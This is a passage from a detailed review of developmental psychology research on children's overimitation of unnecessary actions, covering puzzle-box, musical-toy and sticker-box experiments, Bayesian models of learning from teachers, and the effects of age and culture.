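The chimpanzees behaved as a learner should if it thinks the demonstrator is competent and only wants the reward. They copied everything when they could not see which steps mattered, and dropped the useless steps when they could. The children copied the useless steps even then, which Horner and Whiten attribute to a greater susceptibility to cultural conventions, perhaps combined with a different focus of attention. The comparison can't establish this, because children and chimpanzees differ in many other ways, and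 the demonstrator belonged only to the children's species. But the difference in copying has held up. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans all drop actions they identify as irrelevant.

### Trying to stop children from copying

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behaviour and tried hard to prevent it. They suspected that children who see an adult deliberately handle a new object automatically assume that all of the adult's purposeful actions are causally necessary. If so, children should keep copying even when the whole situation discourages it, whereas if they copy only to be sociable or out of habit, they should be fairly easy to stop.

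The researchers first trained 63 children aged three to five to spot useless actions. An experimenter took toy dinosaurs out of eight familiar, see-through containers, adding a pointless action each time. For instance, he tapped the side of a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. After each demonstration, the child had to say which actions he "had to do" and which were silly. The experimenter praised correct answers warmly and corrected mistakes.

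Then he brought in an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object with a toy turtle inside. He took out the turtle, again adding a pointless step, such as removing a red bolt from a box or turning a metal basket halfway round inside a cage. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room.

Another 62 children worked with the same objects without watching anyone, and few of them operated the useless parts. Watching the adult multiplied the odds that a child would operate these parts by 147 for the box, 22 for the cage and 5 for a third object, a dome. The children who had been best at identifying silly actions copied as often as the others.

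The next test put the children under time pressure. The experimenter told each child that the study was over and handed out a prize, while an assistant brought the objects back, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter then pretended to remember that the assistant sometimes forgot to put the turtles back, said he had to rush, and asked the child to check. Nobody watched the child check. Copying did not fall significantly for the cage or the dome. It fell for the box, but children still removed the bolt four times as often as those who had never seen a demonstration.

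Finally, the experimenter warned 29 new children directly. After the same training, he reminded them of the feather, said that he might do something "silly and extra" with the new object, and told them to do only what was necessary. He repeated the instruction before leaving the room. These children copied the unnecessary steps about as often as those he had not warned.

The hurried test is strong evidence that children don't copy only to please the person in front of them, though they may still have been following a lesson or rule they had learned earlier. The warning is weaker evidence that children cannot help copying. With 29 children divided between two objects, the researchers could have detected only a large drop in copying. The experimenter also said that he might do something silly without saying which action it would be, so each child had to work out whether the bolt was like the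 feather.

It is hard to say how obvious it was that the bolt was unnecessary. The children who saw no demonstration found the turtle easily, but they could do that without wondering what the bolt was for. A child who has just watched an adult deliberately remove it has a new reason to think it matters. The training should have weakened that reason, because the same adult had already performed a series of pointless actions. A child who reasoned carefully about the adult's competence or teaching skill should have trusted him less. The children did not, which is the best support for an automatic process.

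### Do children think the step is necessary?

If children copy an unnecessary step because they have misunderstood the object, those who copy should believe that the step does something. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested this with 94 children aged five to eight, using objects too simple to misunderstand. For example, an adult got a toy duck out of a box by undoing the clips, tapping the lid twice with a finger (a useless step) and lifting the lid off. The experimenter then asked the children to get the duck out as quickly as they could. Even so, 62% of them copied at least one useless action in five trials.

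Afterwards the children rated each action on a scale from sensible, pictured as a smartly dressed man, to silly, pictured as a clown. Children who had copied a useless action rated it as slightly sillier than children who had left it out. The difference only just reached statistical significance, but it was the opposite of what we would expect if the children had held a false belief about the box. *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children* (Wang and Meltzoff, 2020) reports that later work by Lyons also found that children would acknowledge, when asked, that the actions they copied were unnecessary.

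Marsh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Kenward and colleagues, who asked five-year-olds before their turn whether they would perform the useless action and why. Only 10% gave a causal reason, and the other 90% could not justify the action. Five-year-olds often cannot explain what they believe, so this result is weaker evidence against Lyons than it seems.

Other evidence suggests that some children do make causal mistakes. Frick, Schleihauf and colleagues (2021), in *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children*, note that children copy useless actions more often when the actions touch the container holding the reward. A child trying only to be sociable would have no obvious reason to make this distinction. Lyons and colleagues found similar evidence with the cage. When the experimenter had turned the basket by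 an awkward handle on top, 78% of the children who copied him found an easier way to turn it, so they cared about efficiency but still took the unnecessary step.

Marsh and colleagues propose, as a compromise, that children under five copy unnecessary steps mainly because they mistake them for causes, and that older children do so mainly for social reasons. The children's ages in the two sets of experiments fit this proposal, but the objects also differed. A child might well think that removing a bolt releases a turtle, but could not think that tapping a lid releases a duck.

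### A rule about how people do it

Kenward argues that children think the useless step is part of the proper way to do the task, and Stefanie Keupp, Tanya Behne and Hannes Rakoczy separately argue the same. In a typical test, the child watches an adult, takes a turn, and then sees a puppet get the reward without doing the useless step. Many children object and tell the puppet what it should have done.

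How the adult introduces the task affects these protests. Children criticise a puppet that skips the step if she presents the task as an activity with a name ("this is how daxing is done"), but generally not if she presents it simply as opening a box. The movements and the box are the same in both cases, so a mistaken belief about the mechanism cannot explain the difference. This difference is the best evidence for the rule-based explanation. Wang and Meltzoff describe a similar result with an adult who touched each bead to her forehead while making a necklace. Children copied this only when the experimenter told them that everyone there always did it.

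A rule cannot easily explain all copying, though. The children in Lyons's study kept operating the useless parts when they only had to check for a turtle, in a task that nobody had presented as a custom. Anyone who replies that they had already learned a rule from the demonstration must then explain why a child would infer a rule from watching an adult take a turtle out of a box but not from watching an adult thread beads.

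### Being like the demonstrator

Children may also copy to be like the person they are with. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* (2025) describes the most direct evidence, an experiment by Mark Nielsen and Cornelia Blank. Children aged four and five saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it with unnecessary steps. They were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room, and tended to use the efficient one when they were alone. They evidently knew both methods and chose between them depending on who was there.

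The children in Marsh's experiment copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions when they watched a live adult, compared with 1.2 when they watched a video. The researchers take this to mean that children copy more when social interaction is possible. Young children also learn less from video in general, but this deficit is thought to fade by about age three.

Results are less favourable when researchers vary how likeable the demonstrator is. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children initially copied helpful and unkind demonstrators equally, and preferred the helpful one only after they knew the task had more than one solution. Frick's group had a demonstrator either smile or keep a neutral face at the end of a video, which made no difference to copying.

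The joint-action experiment included 101 children aged three to six in kindergartens in Vienna and Budapest. They watched either one adult, or two adults working together, open a wooden box. The demonstration included an unnecessary step, touching the top of the box with a T-shaped stick. The researchers expected more children to copy this step when two adults moved the stick together, because children might take joint behaviour as a sign of a shared custom. But 58% copied it after watching one adult and 49% after watching two, a difference that was not significant. The data are consistent with a second adult raising the odds of copying by about half, but not with doubling them.

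The adults avoided looking at each other during the demonstration, so some children may not have realised that the adults were cooperating. When the children took their turn after a joint demonstration, an adult waited for them to reach for the stick first, which the children could have read as hesitation. The box was also opaque, which makes copying more reasonable. In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues would not count copying as overimitation if the child could not have perceived that the step was irrelevant.

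### Copying without a teacher

If children copy useless steps because they infer that someone is teaching them, they should copy less when the demonstrator gives no sign of addressing them. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment cited by Marsh and colleagues, in which infants of 14 to 16 months copied more unnecessary actions if the adult had looked at them and made a relevant remark than if she had looked at the wall and said something irrelevant. But the relevant remark alone may have been enough to direct the infants' attention to the task.

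Older children respond differently. In Marsh's experiment, the adult paused once in each demonstration and looked at the child for about a second, either just before the useless action or just before a useful one. Looking before the useless action did not increase copying overall, and it reduced copying among the older children. The researchers suggest that the glance may have made these children think about the action and notice that it was pointless, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. Because every demonstration included a glance, the experiment compared only the timing of glances and can't show what happens without one.

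Wang and Meltzoff removed the cues altogether. They tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, a city in eastern China, with four objects and three useless actions for each. An adult might, for example, stroke a doorbell with a make-up brush before ringing it. With half of the children who saw a demonstration, she smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. With the other half she spoke in a neutral voice and kept her eyes on the object. The researchers also let half of the children play with each object for 30 seconds first. The children then produced the following average numbers of useless actions, out of a possible 12:

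| | Teaching cues | No teaching cues |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to play first | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Played with the object first | 9.0 | 8.9 |

Children who saw no demonstration produced 4.7 of these actions by chance, so children still copied a great deal from the adult who gave no cues. Teaching cues made no significant difference, while earlier play reduced copying slightly but significantly. Among children who had not handled the objects, those who received cues copied almost one more action, as one would expect if children look for instruction mainly when an object is new. That difference could easily be due to chance, and even if real, it accounts for only about a sixth of what the demonstrations added.

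Wang and Meltzoff suggest that ostensive cues may matter less in China, where parents traditionally teach more strictly and use fewer of them. They could test this by running the same procedure in another country. But they also cite Western experiments with a similar outcome, in which five-year-olds copied unnecessary actions whether or not the adult was communicating with them, and three-year-olds copied a novel action from an adult who gave no ostensive cues.

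A defender of the teaching account can reply that the experiment is itself a kind of lesson. Hoehl and colleagues make the related point that a child in a study knows the event is special, sees an adult handle an interesting new object, and then gets a turn. She may conclude that there is something to learn even if the adult never looks at her. She may also copy carefully to show that she was paying attention.

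This reply does not apply to the field experiment in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, in which most people who watched a stranger copied useless steps without knowing that they were in a study. The stranger did not interact with them, and the participants included both adults and children. This experiment and the results for three-, four- and five-year-olds show that people overimitate without any ostensive cue. Inferring that they are being taught may still make people copy more in some circumstances, but it can't be the general explanation.

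### When children leave the step out

Children do not always copy useless steps. In *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly “optimal-” rather than “over-” imitators* (2017), Evans, Laland and colleagues showed four- to six-year-olds at British science centres a video of four women taking a sticker out of a transparent box. Some or all of the women first slid a door open and shut twice for no reason. On their first attempt, 86% of children copied this when all four women did it, 41% when three did, and 14% when only one did. Of the children who saw no video, 16% did it anyway.

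One woman leaving out the step was thus enough to halve the copying, even though the other three performed it. Children of this age do take majorities into account. A separate group saw the women use two equally good methods to get the sticker, and 76% of them chose the method that three of the four women had used.

Evans and colleagues regard this as evidence against the idea that children copy the step because they misunderstand how the box works. Once a child has seen someone get the sticker without sliding the door, she knows that the step is unnecessary, so a misunderstanding can't explain why three demonstrators produced more copying than one. That argument is sound for the 41%, but it doesn't show what the 86% were thinking, because they never saw anyone leave the step out. Many of them may have thought the step was necessary, or they may have taken it to be a rule because everyone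 did it. Both explanations predict the sharp drop in copying when one woman leaves the step out.

Children can also revise what they do after some practice. When all four women had slid the door, 70% of the children slid it on all three attempts, while 92% stuck with the method they had seen for getting the sticker. This partly fits a strategy known as "copy all, refine later", in which a learner first copies everything, then drops steps as she gains experience. But most of the children were still sliding the door on their third attempt.

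Experience before the demonstration seems to matter more. Frick and colleagues gave 131 French and German children aged nine and ten a pipe-cleaner, a piece of string and a bottle with a small bucket inside. The children had a minute to get the bucket out, and 69% succeeded, nearly all by bending the pipe-cleaner into a hook. A video then showed an adult do something useless before making the hook. Children who had failed on their own were more likely to copy the useless action than those who had succeeded. Someone who already has a working method has less need to trust a stranger's, whether or not the stranger is teaching.

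The same experiment tested whether children find it harder to identify a useless action when the demonstrator uses one tool throughout, as Horner and Whiten's did. In one version, the adult made a loop at one end of the pipe-cleaner and a hook at the other. In the second, she laid the string in a circle around the bottle and then made the hook with the pipe-cleaner. Children copied the loop more often than the circle. Frick and colleagues conclude that the hook's usefulness made the loop seem useful too. However, the two useless actions differed in more than the tool, because a loop on the end of a wire also looks much more likely to catch a bucket than a string lying on a table does.

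Copying in most of these experiments takes a child only a few seconds. Nielsen and colleagues tested Australian and South African Bushman children in an experiment where copying meant giving up a greater reward. According to *I wanna be like you* (2025), the children still overimitated. If so, children don't copy only because it takes so little effort, although the result leaves open how large a loss they would accept. Keupp and colleagues found in 2016 that children copied a useless action much less often when it destroyed something valuable that belonged to someone else. They still copied it more often if the adult had introduced the task as a custom, so the wish to follow a rule still influenced them despite the harm.

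### Age and culture

Overimitation is least common in toddlers and increases with age, which is hard to explain if it is a mistake. In *I wanna be like you*, infants aged 16 to 21 months received three boxes with toys inside. An adult addressed each infant and demonstrated every box twice. About 41% of the infants copied at least one useless step, such as tapping the lid. On average, the infants copied 16% of the useless steps and 89% of the useful ones. The experiment lacked a comparison group that had not seen the demonstrations, so some of the taps may have been ordinary play.

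The researchers also tested whether infants who cared more about their own group copied more. They showed each infant a woman and a robot offering identical toys, and recorded which toy the infant reached for. These choices were unrelated to how much the infants copied. But the infants chose the robot's toy as often as the woman's, so the test may not have measured attachment to a group, and the result is weak evidence about whether infants copy to be sociable.

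In tasks with longer sequences of actions, copying of unnecessary steps remains rare at age two, becomes common between three and five, and continues to increase after that. In Marsh's experiment, eight-year-olds copied more than five-year-olds, but only when they watched a live adult. Eight-year-olds understand boxes better than five-year-olds, so they presumably copy for a social reason or because they have learned that adults often have reasons they can't see. But when the demonstrators in Evans's study disagreed, older children were more likely than younger ones to leave out the useless step on their first attempt.

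Differences between boys and girls are less consistent. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* found that boys in several cultures copied useless actions more than girls did. In Evans's experiment, however, girls were more likely than boys to keep performing a useless step over repeated attempts.

Most of the evidence comes from Western children, but children elsewhere also overimitate. Nielsen and Keyan Tomaselli reported in 2010 that Bushman children in the Kalahari copy useless steps. The children were aged 2 to 13, and the older ones copied more, as in Western samples. The children in Xuzhou likewise copied most of what they saw.

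The clearest exception comes from the Aka of the Congo Basin, who live mainly by hunting and gathering. In 2015, Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett reported that Aka children copied useless steps less than Aka adults did, and less than the children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. Frick and colleagues note that overimitation appears later in some populations and is less frequent in others. Since Aka adults do copy such steps, the children's low rate may reflect a later start more than a lasting difference in how the Aka learn.

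## The same actions shown with different intentions

Researchers can test whether a child copies a useless step because she sees the adult as a teacher or merely as competent by showing every child the same actions and results, and varying only what the child can infer about the adult. They also need to know what the child expected beforehand, which is difficult with a bolted box because children already have ideas about bolts. In 2011, Buchsbaum and colleagues addressed this by using a toy whose workings weren't obvious and giving enough demonstrations to calculate what a child should conclude.

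### A toy that plays music

The toy was either a blue ball with rubbery bumps or a stuffed toy with rings and tabs. An experimenter told the child that the toy played music, but that she had never played with it and didn't know how to make it go. She then tried five sequences of three actions, such as knocking on the toy, stretching it and rolling it. She did each sequence twice, and acted pleased when music played and disappointed when it didn't. She controlled the music with a hidden remote.

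The 81 children were about four and a half years old on average. Each of three groups of 27 saw a different pattern of evidence. In the table, each letter stands for one action.

| Pattern | Music followed | Silence followed |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC (three times) | DEC, EDC |
| BC | ABC, DBC, EBC | ADC, AEC |
| C | ABC, DBC, EBC, ADC, AEC | – |

In the BC pattern, the successful sequences open with different actions but always end with B and then C. The two sequences that end in C without B before it produce silence. A child who keeps track of this could suspect that B and C are enough. In the C pattern, every sequence works, so C may be enough by itself.

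Each child then had a turn, and the researchers analysed only what the child did up to the first burst of music:

| Pattern | Did only C | Did only BC | Copied a full successful sequence | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 2 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| BC | 0 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |

The experimenter never performed BC or C alone, so the children who did so had picked a part out of a longer routine. They could not have found that part by counting how often they saw each action, because every action appeared equally often in each position in all three patterns. The BC and C groups saw identical actions and differed only in when the music played, yet one group shortened the routine to BC and the other to C, so confusion alone does not explain why they shortened it.

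### Why variation helps

Repetition helps a learner find the unnecessary steps in a routine only if something changes. The ABC group saw the successful sequence six times, counting repeats, but had no way to tell whether its first action mattered. Most children in puzzle-box experiments have the same problem, because the adult does the same thing every time. The children Evans and colleagues tested copied the sliding-door step much less when one woman in four left it out.

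Everyday actions vary a lot, as with the hand-wiping before the peanut butter. Buchsbaum, Seiver and colleagues (2012), in *Learning about Causes from People and about People as Causes*, give another example. At a front door, people nearly always turn the knob but only sometimes put down groceries or ring the bell first.

Failures help too. The BC group learned from the silence after ADC and AEC that C was not enough, which successes alone could not have taught them. People who are merely acting provide both kinds of evidence unintentionally, because they vary their habits and make mistakes.

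### What the model assumes

The researchers compared the children with a Bayesian model. Each hypothesis in the model is a list of sequences of actions, any one of which produces music. The model also assumes that children have two expectations before they see anything. One is that an effect usually has few causes, which favours short lists. The other is that longer sequences are more likely to be causes, which represents the belief that adults do not usually add pointless actions.

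The researchers chose a value for each assumption to fit the children's behaviour. With these values, the chance that a given sequence is on the list is about 3% for a single action, 10% for a pair and 31% for a set of three.

The two assumptions support different explanations of the BC pattern. The preference for few causes favours BC alone as the cause of the music, while the preference for long sequences favours three separate causes, ABC, DBC and EBC, that happen to end alike. With the published values, the probability that BC is enough is 79%.

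The model assumes that a child picks a hypothesis, which is a list of sequences, in proportion to its probability and then performs one of the sequences on that list. Many of the likely lists contain both BC and a longer sequence, so the model predicts BC about 49% of the time and a full sequence about 51%. Of the 17 children who did one or the other, 7 did BC and 10 did a full sequence.

This rule for choosing describes the group well, but it is not the best way to get music. A full sequence ends in BC, so it would work under either explanation, while BC alone had about a one in five chance of failing. A child who only wanted to hear the tune should have copied all three actions. The seven who did BC may have wanted to save effort or test an idea. Each child responded only once, so, as the researchers acknowledge, each may have been unsure, or some may have been sure of one answer and some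 of the other.

### A demonstrator who knows the toy

In a second experiment, the researchers showed the BC pattern to another 27 children. This time the experimenter said she would show the child how the toy worked, including some things that made it play music and some that did not. After each sequence she remarked "See? It played music" or "See? No music", as though she had expected the result.

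| Demonstrator | Copied a full successful sequence | Did only BC | Did something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know the toy | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Knows it and is teaching | 14 | 0 | 13 |

The model predicts this change because a teacher who knew that BC was enough could have shown only BC. Instead, she performed another action before BC every time, which makes more sense if the toy needs all three actions.

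The teachers and actors in the sticker-box example give a rough idea of the size of the effect. A teacher in that example would include an unnecessary step one time in four. If the same were true of each of the three musical sequences, the probability that BC is enough would fall from 79% to about 5%. A demonstrator who knew how the toy worked but only wanted music would include an unnecessary step half the time, and the probability would fall to 32%. On these invented figures, well over half of the drop to 5% comes from believing that she knows the toy, and the rest from believing that she is teaching.

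The experiment cannot separate these two beliefs, because the demonstrator had either both knowledge and the aim of teaching, or neither. Separating them would require a demonstrator who knew how to get music but was not teaching. This would be awkward to stage with this toy, because someone who knew how to get music and only wanted to hear it would have no reason to perform two silent sequences, twice each.

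The teacher might also be varying the opening action to show that it doesn't matter, as a parent might unlock a door with a bag in one hand, then an umbrella, then nothing. The children's inference is sound only if they thought the teacher was free to leave the action out and would have done so if she could. None of them did BC alone, so either they thought this or they trusted her too much to try a shortcut.

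The result is less dramatic than later summaries suggest. In their 2012 chapter, Buchsbaum and colleagues write that almost all the children with the knowledgeable teacher reproduced a complete sequence. Only 14 of the 27 did, so the description is accurate only if one ignores the 13 who did something else, such as putting the actions in a new order. The rise from 10 to 14 could easily be chance. The fall from 7 to 0 is better evidence (p is about 0.01 on an exact test), although the researchers compared two experiments and did not randomly assign children to the two demonstrators.

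Children who watched the ignorant demonstrator differed from those who watched the teacher mainly in how often they used the shortcut that the evidence supported. The ignorant demonstrator's suggestion that they figure out the toy together does not seem to have simply encouraged children to experiment, since they did not try more new combinations than the children who watched the teacher.

This was a fair test of the model because the researchers kept the values they had fitted to the first experiment. Its predictions still correlated with the children's choices at 0.99, but that figure is based on only a few proportions. The model also covers only the demonstrated sequences and their endings, so it makes no prediction about the children who did something else.

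Buchsbaum and colleagues offer these results as a statistical account of overimitation, in which children copy an extra step when the evidence makes it reasonably likely to matter. This explains why the same child might copy everything in one experiment and be selective in another. However, no child could see inside the toy, so the first action was not visibly useless. Copying a tap on a clear box is harder to explain. The account can cover it only if the child trusts the adult over what she can see, or thinks the step has some social purpose.

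Reading a demonstration as teaching can also help children find an answer they would otherwise miss. *The Transformative Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis* (Moll, 2017) reports two experiments in which four-year-olds tried to get a floating object out of a narrow tube, which they could do only by adding water. Almost none thought of this unaided. When an adult first presented a video that hinted at the solution as something to learn from, 69% succeeded in one experiment and 75% in the other. The same video without the teaching was less effective in both experiments, and in the first it did not raise success above the unaided level. Because the video was the same, differences in the filmed actions can't explain the result. The adult may have helped simply by showing children that the video was relevant to the tube, but that is still useful to learn from a teacher.

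### Three demonstrators and two boxes

Later experiments use sticker boxes to separate knowledge from teaching. Each box has two controls, such as a dial and a lever, and the demonstrator always uses both before a sticker comes out, though only the second is needed. Because every demonstration succeeds, a person who just wants a sticker could plausibly behave this way.

Tecwyn and colleagues describe the three demonstrators in their 2020 paper. The first stands sideways reading a clipboard and works the controls without looking or noticing the sticker. The second watches the box, picks up the sticker and examines it, but ignores the child. The third makes eye contact, calls the child by name, looks back and forth between the child and the box, and says "Look, a sticker!"

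The researchers also vary how plausible it is that the first step matters. In the connected version, both controls are on the box that holds the stickers. In the disconnected version, the first control is on a small, unconnected box. A learner who attends only to mechanics should copy the first step less often in the disconnected version, whoever demonstrates it. A learner who also recognises teaching should hesitate less to copy it when the demonstrator is a teacher, because a helpful person would not use the separate box without a reason.

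In an August 2025 preprint, Buchsbaum and colleagues tested 39 children aged three to five and 21 capuchin monkeys on this kind of task. Both species learned from the demonstrations, and both took account of how plausible the first step was and whether the demonstrator was communicating. The researchers compared each species with models of learners who make different assumptions, and concluded that only the children may treat communicative cues as a sign of teaching.

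Tecwyn and colleagues described the children's results more clearly when the work was still a manuscript. Children copied both of the teacher's actions even when the first was on the separate box, but they were less likely to copy that implausible action from the adult who ignored them and just got a sticker. This evidence is more direct than that from the musical toy, because both adults clearly acted deliberately and saw their actions work.

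It also appears to conflict with the results from Xuzhou, where teaching cues made no significant difference. But those children performed about nine of the twelve useless actions even without cues, so cues could add little. A teacher can change a child's mind only about a step the child would otherwise doubt, and a dial on a separate box is easier to doubt than a brush on a doorbell. Still, 39 children is a small sample for comparing three demonstrators and two boxes, and a larger replication would be useful.

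If eye contact and a raised voice can change what a capuchin copies, the same change in a child does not prove that she has inferred an intention to teach. The researchers base their conclusion that children make this inference on which model fits the whole pattern of copying, so it depends on how good the models are. Capuchins also have far less experience of being taught than four-year-olds, so the difference between the species need not be innate.

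### Toddlers leave the first step out

Natural pedagogy predicts that much younger children will also copy more from a teacher. Tecwyn and colleagues tested 42 toddlers aged 18 to 30 months in three sessions at least a week apart. In the first session the adult used a single control, and 37 toddlers went straight to it on their turn, so they could evidently learn from watching. In the other two sessions they saw the two-step routine, once with the connected box and once with the disconnected one. Each toddler saw only one type of demonstrator.

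The toddlers usually ignored the first step and operated only the second. They performed the first step for 12% of the stickers they obtained, compared with 67% for the preschoolers. The toddlers copied this step less when it was on the separate box, so they cared about physical plausibility. Who demonstrated the steps made no significant difference, even though the teacher also tapped the boxes and announced the result.

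The toddlers' low figure partly reflects what they learned during their turns. The second control released a sticker every time, so a toddler who skipped the first control found out immediately that it was unnecessary. Toddlers used the first control less and less over the five stickers. Preschoolers had the same chance to learn this and still copied far more.

*One- and Two-Year-Olds Grasp That Causes Must Precede Their Effects* (Tecwyn, Mazumder and Buchsbaum, 2023) makes it unlikely that toddlers avoided the separate box because it was further away, or chose the last control because they remembered it best. An adult operated one control, a sticker dropped, and the adult then operated another control. When both controls were on the main box, 29 of 41 toddlers began with the one used before the sticker dropped. When that control was on a separate box about 20 centimetres away, 28 of 42 still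 began with it, although the other control was closer and had been used more recently. Most then used the same control again, so they were not just repeating the adult's routine.

### What changes between two and four

Tecwyn and colleagues consider two explanations for the difference between toddlers and preschoolers. Recognising a teacher may depend on understanding other minds, and children typically don't show a firm grasp of other people's beliefs until around four. Alternatively, toddlers may find it hard to accept that one result can need two actions.

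The model that best fitted the toddlers' data gave single-action causes a prior probability of 0.93. For preschoolers, the researchers did not need to assume any preference for single actions. The two age groups were almost equally doubtful about the separate box.

Even if toddlers understood teaching, a prior of 0.93 would hide it. Suppose a toddler starts out 7% sure that the first step is necessary. By the method used for the sticker box, she should be 13% sure after watching someone who only wants a sticker, and 14% sure after watching a teacher. Because she already strongly expects one action to be enough, a teacher has little need to leave out the other, so she learns little from seeing it included. An experiment with 42 toddlers could not detect a difference of one percentage point.

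This fits the results of the model comparison. A model of a learner who distinguishes deliberate from absent-minded actions, but not teaching from acting, fitted the data only trivially better than a model of one who also recognises teaching. The two models differed by 0.92 on the Akaike information criterion, a standard measure of model fit, and researchers generally look for a difference of at least 2. The paper's conclusion that toddlers were best described as insensitive to teaching is therefore stronger than its figures justify. The figures are equally compatible with toddlers who understand teaching but do not believe in two-step causes.

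Tecwyn, Mahbub and colleagues (2021), in *Can 1- and 2-year-old toddlers learn causal action sequences?*, directly tested toddlers' difficulty with two-step sequences. An adult showed 55 one- and two-year-olds that using two controls in order released a sticker, but using the second alone did not. The children could therefore see that the first step was necessary without guessing the adult's intentions. Yet one-year-olds performed the two actions in quick succession on only 4% of their attempts, and two-year-olds on 27%. The two-year-olds still obtained more than four of the five available stickers on average, largely by trying the controls until something worked.

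Another 54 toddlers saw the second control work both by itself and after the first. They began with the second control 74% of the time, compared with about half the time for toddlers who had seen it fail. So the toddlers took in some of the evidence. But quick two-step sequences were no more common when both steps were necessary than when one was enough.

If toddlers can't reliably copy two steps when they need both, their failure to copy an unnecessary one is weak evidence about whether they recognise a teacher. Overimitation may also increase with age partly because children get better at remembering and carrying out longer routines, without any change in how they think about the demonstrator.

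A belief in single causes can't fully explain the difficulty. A toddler who was certain that one action was enough, and who had seen the second control fail, should have concluded that the first control was responsible and gone straight to it, but only half did. Tecwyn and colleagues suggest that toddlers may also forget the actions or their order, especially after watching two different demonstrations in alternation. The adult's remark "Oh, no sticker" may have added to the difficulty by suggesting that she was exploring the box and did not know how it worked.

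Studies that require only one action offer some evidence that toddlers already respond to teaching. Tecwyn and colleagues cite experiments in which children of 18 and 24 months were more likely to copy an adult's method when she addressed them. The forehead touch that infants copied from an adult who spoke to them was also a single action. But the monkeys' sensitivity to cues shows that a learner can respond this way without any idea of what a teacher intends.

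Other evidence suggests that children's understanding of teaching keeps developing after toddlerhood. In a 2012 experiment by Lucas Butler and Ellen Markman, three-year-olds learned that an object had an unexpected property, such as being magnetic. They generalised the property to similar objects just as readily when the adult had acted on purpose without teaching as when the adult had taught them. The task did not require a two-step routine, so a dislike of two-step causes can't explain why teaching made no difference.

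Difficulty with two steps is enough to explain how the toddlers behaved at the sticker box, but both abilities may have to develop before a child copies an implausible step because a teacher showed it. Researchers could separate them by first giving toddlers plenty of practice with boxes that need two actions, then repeating the experiment with the three demonstrators. If the practised toddlers copied the teacher more than the adult who ignored them, they must already have been able to tell the two apart. If they copied both equally, researchers could check whether the children who start to favour the teacher are those who have begun to pass tests of what other people believe.

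## What children conclude from what a teacher leaves out

The experiments with the puzzle boxes and the musical toy examined how children interpret a step that the demonstrator included. A teacher also decides what to leave out, and a learner who trusts her can learn from that too. If someone who knows a toy well makes it squeak and says that this is how it works, a child may reasonably conclude that the toy does nothing else.

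Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether preschoolers draw this conclusion. They built a toy out of coloured plastic pipes with four hidden functions. Pulling a yellow tube out of a purple one made a squeak, a button inside a blue tube turned on a light, a small pad played notes, and two black tubes contained mirrors that showed the child her own face. The 85 children averaged just under five years old.

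In the teaching group, the experimenter said she would show the child how her toy worked, and made it squeak twice. The interrupted group saw the same lesson, but immediately afterwards she said she had to stop because she had forgotten to write something down. In the accident group, she said she had just found the toy, made it squeak as if by mistake, and did it again as if surprised. The last group saw no demonstration. She then invited every child to play with the toy and figure out how it worked, and walked away.

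| Group | Time playing | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accident | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children in the teaching group tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. They also stopped playing sooner than the accident group, but only by 14 seconds on average, so playing time is the weakest of these measures. Their shorter playing time does not explain why they tried fewer things, because they had already tried fewer kinds of action in the first minute.

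Bonawitz and colleagues compared the teaching group with the other three groups combined, which doesn't show that those three were alike. On some measures, the interrupted group fell between the teaching group and the accident group. In the first minute, its children tried 3.8 kinds of action, compared with 3.2 in the teaching group and 4.9 in the accident group. This makes sense because the experimenter broke off only after she had shown the squeak, so some children may have thought the lesson was over and others that she had more to show.

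### Why a missing function is evidence

The reasoning follows the same model of teaching as the sticker-box example. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a child thinks a simpler toy is equally likely to just squeak or to squeak and light up. She watches someone make it squeak and then stop.

| Demonstrator | Chance of showing only the squeak if the toy also lights up, relative to the chance if it does not | Probability, after watching, that the toy only squeaks |
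|---|---|---|
| Makes it squeak by accident | 1 | 1/2 |
| Likes squeaks | 1 | 1/2 |
| Knows the toy, has no favourite function and uses one | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Teaches | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Someone who makes a toy squeak by accident is just as likely to do so whether or not the toy also has a light, so a child watching learns nothing about the light. The same is true of someone who makes it squeak because she enjoys squeaks. But if she knows the toy and has no favourite, she would use the light half the time if there were one. An action not meant as teaching can therefore give the learner a little evidence about what else a toy does, but only when the learner has no reason to think the person prefers what she did.

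The teacher wants the child to end up with the right idea. If the toy both squeaks and lights up, showing both functions makes the child certain of this, while showing only the squeak leaves her belief at a probability of 1/2. A teacher who chooses between the two demonstrations in proportion to these probabilities shows only the squeak one time in three. If the toy only squeaks, the teacher always shows only the squeak. A child who sees only the squeak can therefore compare how likely that demonstration is in each case, 1 if the toy only squeaks and 1/3 if it also lights up, and conclude that the probability that it only squeaks is 3/4. Further rounds of the same reasoning raise this to 5/6, then 7/8, and gradually closer to 1.

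Bonawitz and colleagues consider a toy with many parts, few of which do anything. A teacher could point out the parts that do nothing, but working parts are rarer, so showing those narrows the possibilities faster. The learner can then assume that the teacher has shown her all the working parts. She may already have doubted that the toy did much else, but a demonstration gives her a new reason to doubt it only if it comes from a teacher.

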